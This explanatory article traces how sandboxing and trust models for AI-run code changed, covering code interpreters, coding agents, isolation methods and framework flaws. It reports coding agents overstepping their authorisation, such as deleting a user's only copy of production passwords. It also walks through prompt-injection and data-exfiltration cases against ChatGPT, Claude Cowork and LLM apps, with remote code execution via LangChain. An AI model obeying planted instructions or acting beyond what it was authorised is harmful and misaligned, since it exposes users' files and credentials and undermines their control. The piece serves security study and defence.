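# How the trust model for running AI-written code changed, 2023 to 2025

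## What it means to run code a model wrote

A program is text, so a language model can write one. At first, programmers mostly read a model's suggestions, kept the useful ones and ran them themselves. From 2023, a series of products began running the code for them. A *code interpreter* runs code the model has written and returns the output to the model. A *coding agent* is a program that lets a model read and edit files and run commands in a loop until it finishes a programming task.

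The place where the code runs has changed more than once. Early services ran it on the provider's own servers in a *sandbox*, an enforced boundary on what running code can read, write or contact. Later tools ran it on developers' own computers, where their passwords and unpublished work were stored, and some of those tools later put it back in a sandbox. Each change affected who could be harmed by the code and who had to behave well to prevent that harm.

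### The loop

Code interpreters and coding agents use the same cycle. A surrounding program, often called the scaffold, sends the model the user's request and some context, such as a list of the project's files. The model replies with code or a structured request to run a command. The scaffold runs it and adds the output, including any error messages, to the conversation. The model then receives the longer conversation and produces the next step. To repair a failing test, for example, the model might open the test file, edit a function, run the tests, get an error about a missing argument, and edit again. The cycle stops when the model signals that it has finished or when the cycle reaches a limit on steps or cost.

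Rombaut (2026), in *Inside the Scaffold*, read the source code of 13 open-source coding agents to see how they arrange this. Seven use the plain cycle as their main structure, and nine let the model choose each next action. Aider, a command-line tool, gives the model far less control. The user picks the files and starts each round, and the model only writes edits, though Aider will run the tests and send errors back to the model a set number of times without asking the user. Agentless uses a fixed series of stages instead of a loop. The number of tools an agent has is a poor guide to what it can do. The deliberately minimal mini-swe-agent gives the model only a command shell, which is enough to read, search, edit and run code.

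In all of these designs, the model only outputs text. The scaffold acts on that text with its own permissions, so any hard limit has to be enforced in the scaffold or beneath it. The code's output matters as much, because it becomes part of the model's next input and can include the contents of a file or web page written by a stranger.

### Five questions about trust

A *trust model* is the list of parties and components that must behave well for running the code to be safe. Security engineers use a related term, the trusted computing base, for the components that must work correctly for a system to be secure. The list in *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026), a position paper by researchers at Google, the University of California San Diego and five other institutions, includes the operating system, the sandbox, the written policy and the checkpoint that permits or rejects each action,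 but not the model. On this view, an agent's surroundings must stay secure even if the model is hostile, just as an operating system must stay secure even if a program is hostile.

The main argument for this is that attackers kept getting past defences built into computer-vision models, and have kept getting past those built into language models without much extra effort. But somebody then has to write the policy, which is difficult for a coding agent. A phone app does a fixed set of things, so its developer can declare the permissions it needs in advance, whereas a coding agent does whatever the user asks. The paper treats translating a loosely worded request into exact permissions as an open research problem.

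Five questions bring out the trust model of any particular arrangement:

1. **Whose machine runs the code?** This settles whose files and accounts are within reach if everything else fails.
2. **With what privileges?** The code may hold all the rights of the person who started it, or only the right to change one folder. The principle of least privilege is to grant what the task needs and no more.
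3. **With what network access?** Code that can read a secret does limited damage if it has no way to send it anywhere. Traffic leaving the place where the code runs is called *egress*.
4. **Who approves a command?** It may be the user, through a prompt on the screen, or a fixed rule, or nobody. People are an unreliable check here, since a user may not understand the prompt and allow something harmful.
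5. **Whose text can reach the model?** The user's request always does. Source files, web pages, package documentation and the output of tools may too.

### Three sources of harm

The simplest source of harm is a mistake. *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (Chen, Tworek and colleagues, 2021) introduced Codex, an early OpenAI model for writing programs, which solved 28.8% of the paper's test problems with a single attempt. Later models do far better on problems of that size. But a wrong path in a delete command can erase a week of someone's work, and a model that runs hundreds of commands has many chances to get one wrong.

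Another source is *prompt injection*, which is text in a file, web page or tool result that the model takes as instructions. The name dates from 2022, when *Prompt injection attacks against GPT-3* (Willison, 2022) relayed a harmless example from Riley Goodside. Goodside instructed the model to translate a sentence into French, but the sentence contained an instruction to ignore those directions and output a joke, which the model did.

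In that example one person wrote the whole prompt. In *Not what you've signed up for*, Greshake, Endres and colleagues (2023) described the indirect form of attack, in which an attacker with no access to the system plants instructions in material that the model is likely to retrieve. They demonstrated such attacks on Microsoft's Bing Chat and on code-completion engines, where the planted text can be inside code that a programmer imports from a public repository. They argued that once a model can call tools, letting it process untrusted text is comparable to executing untrusted code.

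People disagree about whether prompt injection can be fixed. David C makes a good argument for pessimism in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a post that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre published in December 2025. In SQL injection, text typed into a web form runs as a database command. Programmers can reliably prevent this by making the database engine keep commands and data separate. A language model, however, processes instructions and data as one stream of tokens (fragments of words) and predicts the next one. Training a model to favour its real instructions, or marking which parts are data, makes a successful attack less likely but doesn't create a boundary between the two. David C concludes that prompt injection may never be fully mitigated and that designers should limit what the system can do after an attack succeeds. One rule of thumb in the post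 is that a model reading someone's text should be reduced to that person's privileges. Under this rule, a coding agent that opens a stranger's repository would keep almost no rights on the developer's machine.

The remaining source of harm, which involves no error or attacker, is a model that competently pursues the user's goal but goes beyond what the user authorised. *Overeager Coding Agents* (Qu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) treats this as a problem of authorisation. It calls an action overeager if the prompt doesn't allow it, explicitly or implicitly, and the action either changes something or reads from a listed set of sensitive places, such as the folder that holds a user's login keys. In the paper's main example, a user casually asks an agent to tidy a folder containing two junk files, two project files and an old settings file with the only copy of some production passwords. A careful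 agent would delete the junk and ask about the rest, but three of the four agents tested deleted the passwords.

How often a coding agent overreached depended on how the user worded the request. Removing an explicit statement of scope from the prompt raised the share of runs in which Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, took an overeager action from 0.0% to 17.1%. The program running the model mattered even more. Across roughly 7,500 runs, Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex CLI and Google's Gemini CLI overreached in 5.4% to 27.7% of cases, depending on the model, while OpenHands, which asks before continuing, did so in 0.2% to 4.5%.

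Every scenario had to contain a trap that a cautious agent would avoid and a reckless one would spring, so these figures don't estimate how often overreach happens in ordinary work. In *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits*, Lim and Neo (2026) had three recent models continue real coding sessions while a second model steered them towards situations that invite overreach. Average scores ranged from 1.38 to 1.53 on a scale from 1 (least concerning) to 10 (most concerning), and about seven in ten cases scored 1. Overreach therefore looks occasional, with a long tail of more concerning cases. They distinguish overeagerness, where a model is still trying to help, from scheming, where it acts towards goals that diverge from the user's.

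The causes call for different remedies, but an enforced limit works the same way against all of them. Rashidi (2026) argues in *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* that even a perfectly well-behaved model can run a dangerous command if nothing constrains it, and that an attacker who has taken over a model gains nothing if the machine blocks the action. An enforced limit does not prevent harm from the actions it allows. For example, a sandbox that lets an agent edit the project folder also lets it delete the passwords in that folder.

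### Grades of isolation

How reliable a limit is depends largely on the kernel, the core of an operating system. The kernel controls files, memory and devices, and programs can reach these only by sending it requests called system calls.

**An ordinary process** runs with the user's rights and no special barrier, so it can read, change or delete whatever the user can and make the same connections. Rombaut found that Gemini CLI, Aider and OpenCode run commands this way, in the local shell. Operating systems have built-in tools for restricting a single process (Seatbelt on macOS, Landlock and bubblewrap on Linux).

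**A container** is a packaged environment with its own files and its own view of running processes. Docker is the best-known software for making containers, and five of the 13 agents in Rombaut's study use it. From inside, a container looks like a separate computer, but it shares the host's kernel. Agache, Brooker and colleagues (2020), in *Firecracker*, explain that blocking system calls can make a container safer but breaks programs that need those calls. A typical installation of Ubuntu Linux needs 224 system calls. Flaws in container software can also expose the host. Rashidi cites a 2024 vulnerability, since patched, in runc, the component that starts many containers. It accidentally left open a reference to a folder on the host, which a specially made container could use to reach the host's files.

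**gVisor**, an open-source project from Google, puts a substitute kernel between the program and the host kernel. It intercepts each system call and answers it with its own code. In an example from gVisor's documentation, a program requests its process number, and gVisor returns it from its own table without the host kernel receiving the request. Some operations require help from the host, but gVisor then makes its own calls, from a much narrower set, and never passes the program's call through. An attacker would need to defeat both gVisor and the host kernel, which share no code. The drawback is compatibility, because gVisor has not rebuilt every Linux feature. The project now openly markets itself for this use, with a home page titled *The Sandbox Kernel for Agents*.

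**A microVM** is a small virtual machine with a real kernel of its own, started quickly for one task. The processor's hardware helps enforce the boundary around it. Full virtual machines have long offered strong isolation, but they typically take seconds to start and use a lot of memory. Amazon built Firecracker to reduce both startup time and memory use for its cloud services. Agache and colleagues report that a Firecracker microVM starts running application code in under 125 milliseconds, with less than 5 MB of memory overhead, and that one host can create up to 150 per second. Firecracker also reduces the amount of code that has to be correct, with about 50,000 lines compared with more than 1.4 million in QEMU, the program usually used to run virtual machines.

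None of these grades determines whether the code can reach the network or what sits inside the boundary. gVisor's documentation states that an attacker who takes over a sandboxed program still gets everything the sandbox was set up to reach. If a microVM holds a company's cloud password and has an open internet connection, it protects the host computer, but malicious code inside it can still steal the password.

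### The sandbox OpenAI built for Codex

OpenAI faced these choices in 2021, before it had a product that ran code for users. To measure Codex, Chen and colleagues wrote 164 programming problems, each with automatic tests, then ran the programs Codex wrote and counted a program as correct if it passed. At 200 attempts per problem, one full evaluation produces 32,800 programs, far too many for anyone to read before running them.

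"Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code", the paper that introduced Codex, urges caution because publicly available programs have unknown intent and generated programs are often incorrect. GitHub, which supplied Codex's training data, was known to host malicious programs that tamper with the machine they run on. The paper's sandbox therefore had to stop programs from modifying a host or network, gaining a lasting foothold on it, accessing sensitive resources there, or sending data out.

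OpenAI already used containers, but Chen and colleagues judged plain Docker too weak because a container can share the host's resources, which a malicious program could use to reach the host. They chose gVisor as the main protection. They also added firewall rules, enforced in the Linux kernel, that blocked all network connections in or out except those needed to control the experiment.

The five questions have reassuring answers here. The sandbox was designed for the cloud services on which OpenAI ran its training work, so no user's computer was involved. The programs had no rights over the host and almost no network access. No one approved individual programs, and no one needed to, because they could reach so little. During the test, the model received only problems that OpenAI's researchers had written, so outsiders had no way to attempt prompt injection. The loop was also incomplete,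 because the result of each run was used for scoring and never returned to the model.

Products released since then have dropped different parts of this arrangement. The table lists several by year. For the open-source agents, the last column is based on Rombaut's reading of their code in early 2026, and the agents may have worked differently at release.

| Date | Release | Where the code or commands run |
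|---|---|---|
| 2023 | ChatGPT's Code Interpreter | OpenAI's servers, in a sandbox |
| 2023 | Open Interpreter | The user's own computer |
| 2024 | SWE-agent (Princeton and Carnegie Mellon) | A Docker container |
| 2024 | Cline | The developer's machine, with a separate record of file changes for undoing them |
| November 2024 | Model Context Protocol, a standard way to offer tools and data to an agent | Depends on the program offering the tool |
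| 2025 | Claude Code (Anthropic) | The developer's machine |
| 2025 | Codex CLI (OpenAI) | The developer's machine, in an operating-system sandbox |
| 2025 | Gemini CLI (Google) | The developer's machine, in the local shell, with rules on which actions need approval |

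## Code interpreters on the provider's servers

OpenAI's 2021 sandbox for Codex ran programs only to score them, whereas ChatGPT's Code Interpreter ran them for the public and returned the output to the model. OpenAI announced Code Interpreter on 23 March 2023 as one of two plugins (add-on tools for ChatGPT) that it hosted itself, along with a web browser. According to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI debuts new plugin feature for ChatGPT* (2023), only a "small set" of users would get plugins at first. On 6 July 2023, in a Twitter post reproduced by Search Engine Journal, OpenAI announced that it was opening Code Interpreter to all ChatGPT Plus subscribers, who had to switch it on in their settings.

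### One request, step by step

Suppose a user wants a chart of monthly totals from a sales spreadsheet. The user uploads the file to a workspace belonging to that conversation. The model writes a few lines of Python to open it, the service runs them, and the output (the column names, say) goes back to the model. The model then writes code to add up the sales for each month, perhaps gets an error because some dates are in a different format, fixes that and draws the chart. The user downloads the image.

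OpenAI's March announcement, *ChatGPT plugins*, describes how the code ran. Each conversation had its own Python session, which lasted until the conversation ended or a time limit ran out, so later steps could use data loaded earlier. The session had some temporary disk space and a cap on the resources it could use. OpenAI said files "will not persist beyond a single session", as quoted in DailyAI's *OpenAI announces 6 new features for ChatGPT*. A firewall kept the code off the internet, and this was still the rule in July, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI launches ChatGPT code interpreter for better coding using only natural language*.

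OpenAI used a sandbox so that AI-written code would not have "unintended side-effects in the real world". The worry seems to have been mostly about mistakes, which fits the announcement's comparison of the model to "a very eager junior programmer". OpenAI conceded that cutting off the internet made the tool less useful, but called it "the right initial tradeoff". Users soon found that the code couldn't fetch a public dataset, and that if a task needed a Python package OpenAI hadn't installed, they had to find the package file and upload it themselves.

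### What had to hold for this to be safe

ChatGPT didn't ask the user to approve each program before running it. OpenAI could skip this step because a bad program could do little damage. It ran on OpenAI's machine rather than the user's, in a temporary workspace with no connection to anything else.

OpenAI stated this position most plainly in the rules of its bug bounty, which pays outsiders for reporting security flaws. Most companies would treat an outsider's ability to run code on their servers as a serious flaw. OpenAI's rules put this out of scope in Code Interpreter, because running code there is "an intended product feature". Willison (2024), in *OpenAI Public Bug Bounty*, called the rules significantly more useful than the official documentation.

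A report of a suspected escape from the sandbox must include the machine's system details, since the inside is easy to recognise. The account there is named "sandbox", no other user has programs running, and the kernel's build date is given as January 2016. The old date probably comes from gVisor, which has long reported the same version and date by default, rather than from neglect. This suggests that OpenAI was still using gVisor, the protection it chose for Codex.

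The trust model assumed that the AI model, its code and the user could all be wrong or hostile. Users could run any program in the sandbox, so security depended on the sandbox and its firewall. The design also relied on there being nothing valuable inside. OpenAI had no reason to keep secrets there, but users uploaded their own files, because the tool was mainly for analysing files, and any code in the session could read them. The sandbox protected OpenAI's servers and the user's computer, but it didn't protect uploaded files from code in the same session. Their safety depended on that code having no way to send them out.

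The other weak point was that text from outsiders could reach the model. Code Interpreter launched with a web browser and a dozen or so plugins from other companies, and a web page can contain instructions. OpenAI's red team (testers who attack a system before release) had found that plugins without safeguards could carry out prompt injection and misuse information sent to them. OpenAI limited the browser to fetching pages, so it couldn't submit forms, and ran it as a separate service. It acknowledged that this reduced some risks without eliminating them. *GPT-4 Right Out of the Box*, a commentary from the same month, accepted that the sandbox's restrictions were real, provided the user had no other plugin that got around them.

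### The data leak of November 2023

By the autumn of 2023, a ChatGPT Plus subscriber could upload a file, run code on it and open a web page in a single conversation. The security researcher Johann Rehberger reported on Twitter that a web page could use this combination to steal the file. Avram Piltch then reproduced the attack for the Tom's Hardware article *ChatGPT's New Code Interpreter Has Giant Security Hole*.

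Piltch uploaded a file to ChatGPT containing a made-up password and access key, such as a programmer might upload to test a script. He then put up a web page containing a weather forecast and instructions addressed to ChatGPT. When he pasted the page's address into the chat, ChatGPT summarised the forecast and also sent the contents of his file to a server he controlled. The same attack worked with a spreadsheet uploaded for analysis.

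Over several days the attack worked much of the time, but in some chats ChatGPT refused to open the page or replied that it wasn't allowed to send data this way, and in others it produced a link that the user would have had to click. The victim also had to paste in the address of a page containing planted text. Piltch accepted that this might seem far-fetched, but pointed out that an attacker could plant the text in the comments on a site the user trusted.

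In this test, the data apparently left through ChatGPT's ability to open web addresses, which worked outside the sandbox. The firewall around the Python session did not have to fail. OpenAI had isolated the code from the web but let the model move data between the two. Opening an address sends it to whoever runs the server, so a tool that can only fetch pages can still leak data in the address.

OpenAI's documented response was to a closely related leak, in which ChatGPT displayed an image from an attacker's server and sent part of the conversation in the request for the image. Rehberger first reported this in April 2023. In November he built and reported a custom version of ChatGPT that played tic-tac-toe while copying the user's conversation to a third party. According to his account, quoted in TechRadar's *OpenAI says it has fixed a potentially serious ChatGPT flaw*, OpenAI closed the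 ticket after two days as "Not Applicable" and didn't answer two follow-ups, so he went public.

OpenAI released a partial fix in December. ChatGPT's web app now used an OpenAI service to check whether an image's address was safe before displaying the image, according to *OpenAI Begins Tackling ChatGPT Data Leak Vulnerability* on Rehberger's blog, Embrace The Red. He later found ways round the check, and places where OpenAI hadn't applied it, including the iPhone and Mac apps, according to the blog's *OpenAI Explains URL-Based Data Exfiltration Mitigations in New Paper*. OpenAI has since described a broader safeguard, which is meant to stop an agent from quietly leaking a user's data through a web address. OpenAI deliberately stops short of guaranteeing that a page is trustworthy or free of harmful instructions. That limit seems right, because nobody has found a reliable way to stop planted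 text from steering a model, whereas a program can check an address before anything opens it.

### A gap in the firewall

*ChatGPT Data Leakage via a Hidden Outbound Channel* (2026), from the security company Check Point Research, reports that the supposedly isolated Python environment had a path to the public internet. That makes it harder to attribute the 2023 leak to a second tool and conclude that the sandbox had worked.

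OpenAI had blocked direct connections out of the sandbox, but data could still leave hidden in DNS lookups, the requests a computer sends to find the address for a site's name (The Hacker News, 2026). A single malicious prompt could make an ordinary conversation leak the user's messages and uploaded files. An attacker could also have built the exploit into a custom version of ChatGPT. Check Point Research added that the same channel could give an outsider remote control of the sandboxed machine.

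OpenAI told Check Point that it had already identified the problem internally, and it finished deploying a fix on 20 February 2026, according to Security Point Break's *ChatGPT Issue Could Have Enabled Silent Data Leakage* (2026). The Hacker News reported no evidence of malicious use. Still, a firewall that blocks ordinary connections can leave open a channel that looks like routine system traffic. Users had no way to check for one, so the safety of their files depended on OpenAI having thought of every channel.

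### Other ways to host an interpreter

Anthropic began with a different design. The analysis tool it added to its chatbot, Claude, in October 2024 had the model write JavaScript that ran in the user's own web browser. Browsers are built to run code from strangers. They normally keep a page's code away from the rest of the computer, and users rely on that barrier with every site they visit. This design also meant that Anthropic didn't have to run a machine for each conversation. However, a browser tab lacks the command shell and most of the software that make a Linux machine so useful to a model.

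Google also ran AI-written code on its own servers. In 2023 it added code execution to Bard, its chatbot at the time, and it later offered developers a tool in its Gemini service that runs Python written by the model and returns the result. This has the same advantage for the user's computer as OpenAI's design.

Other companies rented out sandboxes. In August 2023, the start-up E2B released a ChatGPT plugin that *ChatGPT Plugin by E2B* (Tizkova, 2023) described as the official code interpreter "on steroids". The plugin gave the model a whole Linux machine in E2B's cloud, where the model could run any terminal command and use almost any programming language. The machine also had internet access, which OpenAI had ruled out five months earlier.

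E2B runs its sandboxes in Firecracker microVMs, which protect its customers well from one another. This protection is against code escaping its sandbox, which did not happen in the 2023 leak. Using E2B also means trusting another company, because a ChatGPT user's data passes from OpenAI to E2B and then to anywhere the code sends it.

OpenAI and Anthropic now sell hosted interpreters to developers too. OpenAI's containers have 1 GB of memory by default and expire after 20 minutes without use, according to Real Python's *OpenAI Code Interpreter*. A session costs $0.03 at that size and up to $1.92 with 64 GB. The short life keeps costs down and limits how long anything an attacker plants in the container can last.

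### How the network came back

Users found ways around the restriction well before the providers relaxed it. In July 2024, Willison got DuckDB, a database program, running in Code Interpreter by uploading the right package file. A few days later he came across a neater method by Nico Ritschel, described in Willison (2026), in *32 posts tagged “code-interpreter”*. Custom versions of ChatGPT can call outside services, and ChatGPT saved any files that came back to the same disk that Code Interpreter used. Ritschel set up a service that fetched packages from the public Python library and passed them to ChatGPT, so software from the internet ran in the sandbox even though the sandbox never contacted the internet.

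This was a harmless use of the same weakness as in the 2023 leak, with files going in instead of out. It also showed why a total ban was hard to sustain, since much programming involves combining packages that other people have written, and a sandbox without them can handle only some programming tasks.

Anthropic made the larger change on 9 September 2025, when it launched a tool for creating and editing files. The tool replaced the browser-based design with a Linux container on a server, where Claude can run shell commands, Python and Node.js (which runs JavaScript outside a browser). Willison (2025) tested the container's network access in *My review of Claude's new Code Interpreter*. Claude's requests for a data file on his site and for Google's home page failed, but installing a Python package worked. All traffic went through an intermediary that checked each destination against an allowlist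 of Anthropic's own services, the code-hosting site GitHub and the main package libraries for Python and JavaScript.

Anthropic warned in its launch post that internet access "may put your data at risk" and told users to monitor their chats closely. Its help page explained that someone could plant instructions in a file or website that trick Claude into running untrusted code in the sandbox, or into reading private data from a connected source and sending it to an outsider. Willison thought that asking users to keep watch unfairly passed the problem on to them, though he admitted he wasn't sure what more Anthropic could do. His criticism is fair, because most people who use this feature to make a spreadsheet can't read the code that makes it, and a leak might take only a second.

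He also wondered why Anthropic still warned about leaks when it had blocked so much of the internet, and guessed that GitHub was the reason. Anyone can have an account there, so allowing traffic to the site also allows sending data to strangers. Claude Cowork, an Anthropic agent for office work that also restricted outgoing traffic to a list of domains, had a similar weakness in January 2026. Willison (2026), in *2 posts tagged “claude-cowork”*, relayed a finding by the security company Prompt Armor that planted instructions could make the agent upload the user's files to an attacker's Anthropic account. The upload could get through because Anthropic's own service for developers was on the list, and filtering by domain doesn't check whose account receives the data.

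ChatGPT's interpreter changed with less publicity. In January 2026, Willison (2026), in *ChatGPT Containers can now run bash, pip/npm install packages, and download files*, reported that it could run shell commands directly, work in ten more programming languages and install Python and JavaScript packages, even on a free account. He could find no announcement from OpenAI. The container still couldn't make general outgoing connections. Its package installers used an OpenAI server that passed on copies from the public package registries. This is tighter than Anthropic's allowlist because the code connects only to OpenAI's server, not to any site where outsiders have accounts. Strangers' code can still get in, since anyone can publish a package.

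ChatGPT could also download a file from the web into the container, so the 2023 leak might have been possible again. Willison asked ChatGPT to assemble an address with extra data in it, then tried to make the download tool open it. The tool rejected the address because it hadn't already appeared in the conversation. ChatGPT's separate browsing tool accepted an address with a short made-up addition, but a filter blocked a longer addition containing earlier prompts. Willison concluded that the design was probably safe, but wondered how well it would withstand an experienced attacker. His caution was reasonable, because OpenAI didn't finish closing the lookup path that Check Point described until almost four weeks later.

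### ChatGPT Work and the end of the sealed session

OpenAI went much further on 9 July 2026 with ChatGPT Work, a mode for longer office tasks. On the web and on phones, it gives the model a cloud computer where code can reach the internet. Shlok (2026), in *Unpacking ChatGPT Work*, reconstructed its design from the outside, largely by questioning the product. Each task runs in an isolated microVM, with 8 processors and 20 GB of memory for Pro subscribers. The isolation is probably at least as strong as that of the 2023 sandbox, but almost everything else has changed.

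The original sessions were temporary, and the sandbox held only what the user had uploaded. Work saves its workspace, restores it onto a new microVM when the user returns, and can connect to email, Slack and cloud storage. It also controls a separately hosted Chrome browser that stays logged in. Shlok signed in to Google during one task and found that a new task was signed in too. OpenAI keeps the login details in the browser service, where the model can't read them, and gives the agent's own cloud computer a copy of the record of which sites the agent may act on. This limits credential theft, but a misled agent can still misuse an account on a site where it may act.

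Willison (2026) published a test of ChatGPT Work, *Understanding ChatGPT Work*, on 30 August. The AI Wire's summary, *Simon Willison's hands-on test of ChatGPT Work* (2026), reports he found that Work's code could apparently contact any domain by default. Willison uses "lethal trifecta" to describe a system that has access to private data, reads text from strangers and can send information out. Work has all three, and he had found no explanation from OpenAI of how it defends against prompt injection. The summary also reports that package installation in ordinary ChatGPT conversations appeared to have stopped working. If so, OpenAI's older interpreter has moved back towards its 2023 limits, while the newer one no longer has those limits.

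### Defaults and warnings in 2026

The details for Claude come from a May 2026 copy of Anthropic's *Create and edit files with Claude*, and those for ordinary ChatGPT conversations come from a June copy of OpenAI's *Data analysis with ChatGPT*.

| Product | What the code can contact by default | What the user or organisation can change |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT, ordinary conversation | Nothing outside | The user can upload data or connect a source |
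| ChatGPT Work, in the cloud | Apparently any domain | The user decides which services to connect |
| Claude Free, Pro and Max | Approved package sources | The user can turn the feature off |
| Claude Team | Nothing, or package sources only (Anthropic's page contradicts itself) | The organisation's owner sets the level |
| Claude Enterprise | Nothing | The owner can allow package sources, chosen domains or nearly the whole internet |

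OpenAI warns about wrong answers, and tells users to review the generated code, the output and the assumptions before relying on a result. Anthropic warns about theft, and calls full internet access the riskiest option. It recommends that cautious organisations start with the network off, then allow package libraries, then add particular domains as needed. It has also limited how long a sandbox can run, prevented users from sharing one, and added a classifier that stops execution when it detects signs of prompt injection.

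Planted instructions can still make Claude send data to an outside server after an organisation turns off the sandbox's network access, if Claude remains connected to an outside service through the Model Context Protocol. Anthropic's claim that turning off network access "eliminates this risk entirely" is therefore too strong. A note further down the same page warns that these connections keep working whatever the network setting, and Anthropic advises organisations to evaluate them separately.

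Shlok reports that Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, has confirmed that ordinary ChatGPT and Work will merge by the end of 2026, so OpenAI will soon have to choose between its two defaults.

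## Frameworks and function calling: code run by the developer's program

In ChatGPT, OpenAI's sandbox separated the model's code from most things of value. Developers who built their own applications on OpenAI's models received only text and had to decide what to do with it. Many used a *framework*, a library of ready-made parts for building such applications. LangChain and LlamaIndex, both written in Python, were among the best known in 2023. Several of their parts ran the model's code inside the developer's program, often on a web server that strangers could reach.

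### A maths question that could take over a server

Language models were unreliable at arithmetic, so LangChain offered LLMMathChain, a component that had the model write a short Python program instead of answering directly. Suppose a shop used it on its website and a customer asked for the price of an £80 coat at 15% off. LangChain would insert the question into a template with instructions to reply in Python, and the model might reply with `print(80 * 0.85)`. LangChain would then pass that text to `exec`, a built-in Python function that runs any text as a program, and the customer would see the answer, 68.

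`exec` does not limit the text to arithmetic. The code runs inside the application, with all the application's rights and access to everything in its memory. The shop's server might hold a database password and the key OpenAI uses to bill the shop. A customer who got the model to write different code could read both. *Generative AI Models* (2024), a report for industry and public authorities, describes a similar maths website, where an attacker might get the model to write code that encrypts the connected database or returns its contents.

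The flaw in LLMMathChain became public in April 2023 as CVE-2023-29374, its number in the public catalogue of software vulnerabilities. GitLab's *CVE-2023-29374* (2023) rates its severity at 9.8 out of 10. The score is high because an attacker could exploit the flaw over a network, without an account or a user's help. The score is more appropriate for a public website running LLMMathChain than for a programmer using it alone, who would be at risk mainly from text copied from elsewhere.

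LangChain released a fix in version 0.0.142, according to the vulnerability database Safety. LLMMathChain now prompted the model for a mathematical expression and passed it to numexpr, a library for numerical calculations, instead of to `exec`. This was a sensible change, because a calculator has no need to open files or run commands. But it depended on numexpr being limited to calculation, and numexpr itself used Python to interpret expressions. In September 2023, GitLab's *CVE-2023-39631* (2023) reported that a remote attacker could run arbitrary code through numexpr in a later version of LangChain. This flaw also scored 9.8, according to Corgea's *Langchain vulnerable to arbitrary code execution via the evaluate function*. LangChain then made numexpr an optional dependency.

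### Twenty flaws in eleven frameworks

LLMMathChain was one of many components built this way. Liu, Deng and colleagues (2023), in *Demystifying RCE Vulnerabilities in LLM-Integrated Apps*, searched 11 Python frameworks for the same weakness. RCE, or remote code execution, means that an attacker runs programs on somebody else's computer. The frameworks ranged from Auto-GPT, with 159,000 GitHub stars (a rough measure of popularity), to Pandas-llm, with 18.

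Their tool, LLMSmith, started from the Python functions that can run code or system commands and traced backwards through each framework to find which functions offered to developers led to them. It found 51 such paths, most only a few steps long. The researchers checked the paths by hand and tried to exploit them on their own machines.

They found 20 flaws, of which 19 allowed remote code execution and one let an attacker read and write files. The frameworks' developers confirmed 17 of them, and 13 received CVE numbers. These totals come from the final version of the paper, presented at the CCS security conference in October 2024. An early draft reported 13 flaws in six frameworks, and *A Survey on Large Language Model (LLM) Security and Privacy* (2023) repeats that count.

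Auto-GPT was the only one of the 11 frameworks tested in which no exploitable flaw was found, because it ran Python code in Docker containers. LangChain had five such flaws, four of which an attacker could trigger with a prompt. The LangChain version tested already included the fix for LLMMathChain, but other components still ran the model's code without checking it.

Some developers had tried to restrict the code from within Python. PandasAI, a framework for asking questions about tables of data, blocked certain keywords and functions, but Liu and colleagues bypassed the restrictions using features of Python. They also used another installed library to bypass a fix in LlamaIndex. Python programs can reach the same function in many ways, so a list of forbidden words is a weaker barrier than one the operating system enforces.

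A few frameworks had some accidental protection. They wrapped the user's question in long instructions about the data, and a short malicious request was often lost among them, so the model didn't write the code the attacker wanted. Attackers could usually get around this by rewording the request, so it wasn't a reliable defence.

### Attacks on working applications

Liu and colleagues then tested whether these flaws mattered in online applications. They searched GitHub for six of the vulnerable functions and found 453 repositories that used them. They looked for web addresses in the repositories' descriptions and discarded broken or unsuitable sites, which left 24 apps with public source code. They found another 27 without public code by searching app directories and social networks for descriptions like those of the first group.

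A model can claim to have run a program and invent the output. To rule this out, the researchers first set tasks that a model of the time could hardly do unaided, such as computing a hash (a long string of characters derived from a text by a fixed formula). They then asked an app to run system commands, contact a server they controlled, and download and run a program.

| Result | Apps, out of 51 |
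|---|---|
| The app appeared able to run code | 20 |
| The researchers ran their own commands on the server | 16 |
| The server could contact any outside address | 16 |
| The researchers could take full control of the server | 14 |
| They could also gain administrator rights | 4 |

One further app let Liu and colleagues manipulate its database but not run programs, which brought the total to 17 of the 51 apps attacked successfully. They had picked apps that seemed likely to be vulnerable, so this isn't an estimate of how many AI applications were. On most of the other apps, the attack failed for reasons other than good protection, since 13 were broken and 10 couldn't run code at all. Among the 20 apps that appeared able to run code, the attack succeeded on 16. Seven of those 16 needed no special technique to get past the model's training or the app's restrictions.

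The researchers could trace resistance to a safeguard in only two apps. Both ran the model's code in the user's browser with Pyodide, a version of Python built for browsers. Anthropic's original analysis tool for Claude later also relied on running code in the user's browser. The researchers thought Pyodide was uncommon because it supports fewer libraries and can be very slow to load the first time.

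An attack on one of these apps could also harm its other users, because a typical web app served everyone from one program, whereas ChatGPT's sandbox gave each conversation a separate session. In tests on copies they ran themselves, Liu and colleagues changed an app's source code to record the OpenAI keys that later visitors entered. The app otherwise worked normally, so visitors had no sign of the change.

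Most of the framework developers answered within a day or two, but their fixes often took a long time. Seven reports to app developers were still unanswered when the paper appeared. The researchers recommended giving the code fewer permissions and isolating it, for example in a rented sandbox such as E2B's. They also doubted that conventional server sandboxes suited these frameworks, because such sandboxes are large and strict limits can break useful features. That concern is valid, but it is a weak reason to keep running untrusted code on the same server as a company's passwords.

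### Function calling, step by step

An app that only needs to send an email or check the weather doesn't have to run code written by the model. On 13 June 2023, OpenAI released *function calling*, in which the model outputs a request naming a function and its arguments, and the developer's program controls whether the function runs. OpenAI had trained new versions of GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 to recognise when a function was needed and to write the request in JSON, a text format that stores data in labelled fields.

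OpenAI's *Function calling and other API updates* (2023) gives the example request "Email Anya to see if she wants to get coffee next Friday". A program could handle it as follows.

1. The developer writes an ordinary function that sends email, and a description of it for the model:

```json
{
  "name": "send_email",
  "description": "Send an email from the user's account",
  "parameters": {
    "type": "object",
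    "properties": {
      "to": {"type": "string"},
      "body": {"type": "string"}
    }
  }
}
```

2. The program sends this description to the model along with the user's message.

3. The model returns a request, shown here in simplified form:

```json
{
  "name": "send_email",
  "arguments": {
    "to": "Anya",
    "body": "Would you like to get coffee next Friday?"
  }
}
```

4. The program reads the request and decides what to do. It might look Anya up in the user's address book, show the user a draft, and send the email only after the user agrees.

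5. The program tells the model what happened. The model then writes a reply to the user or requests another function.

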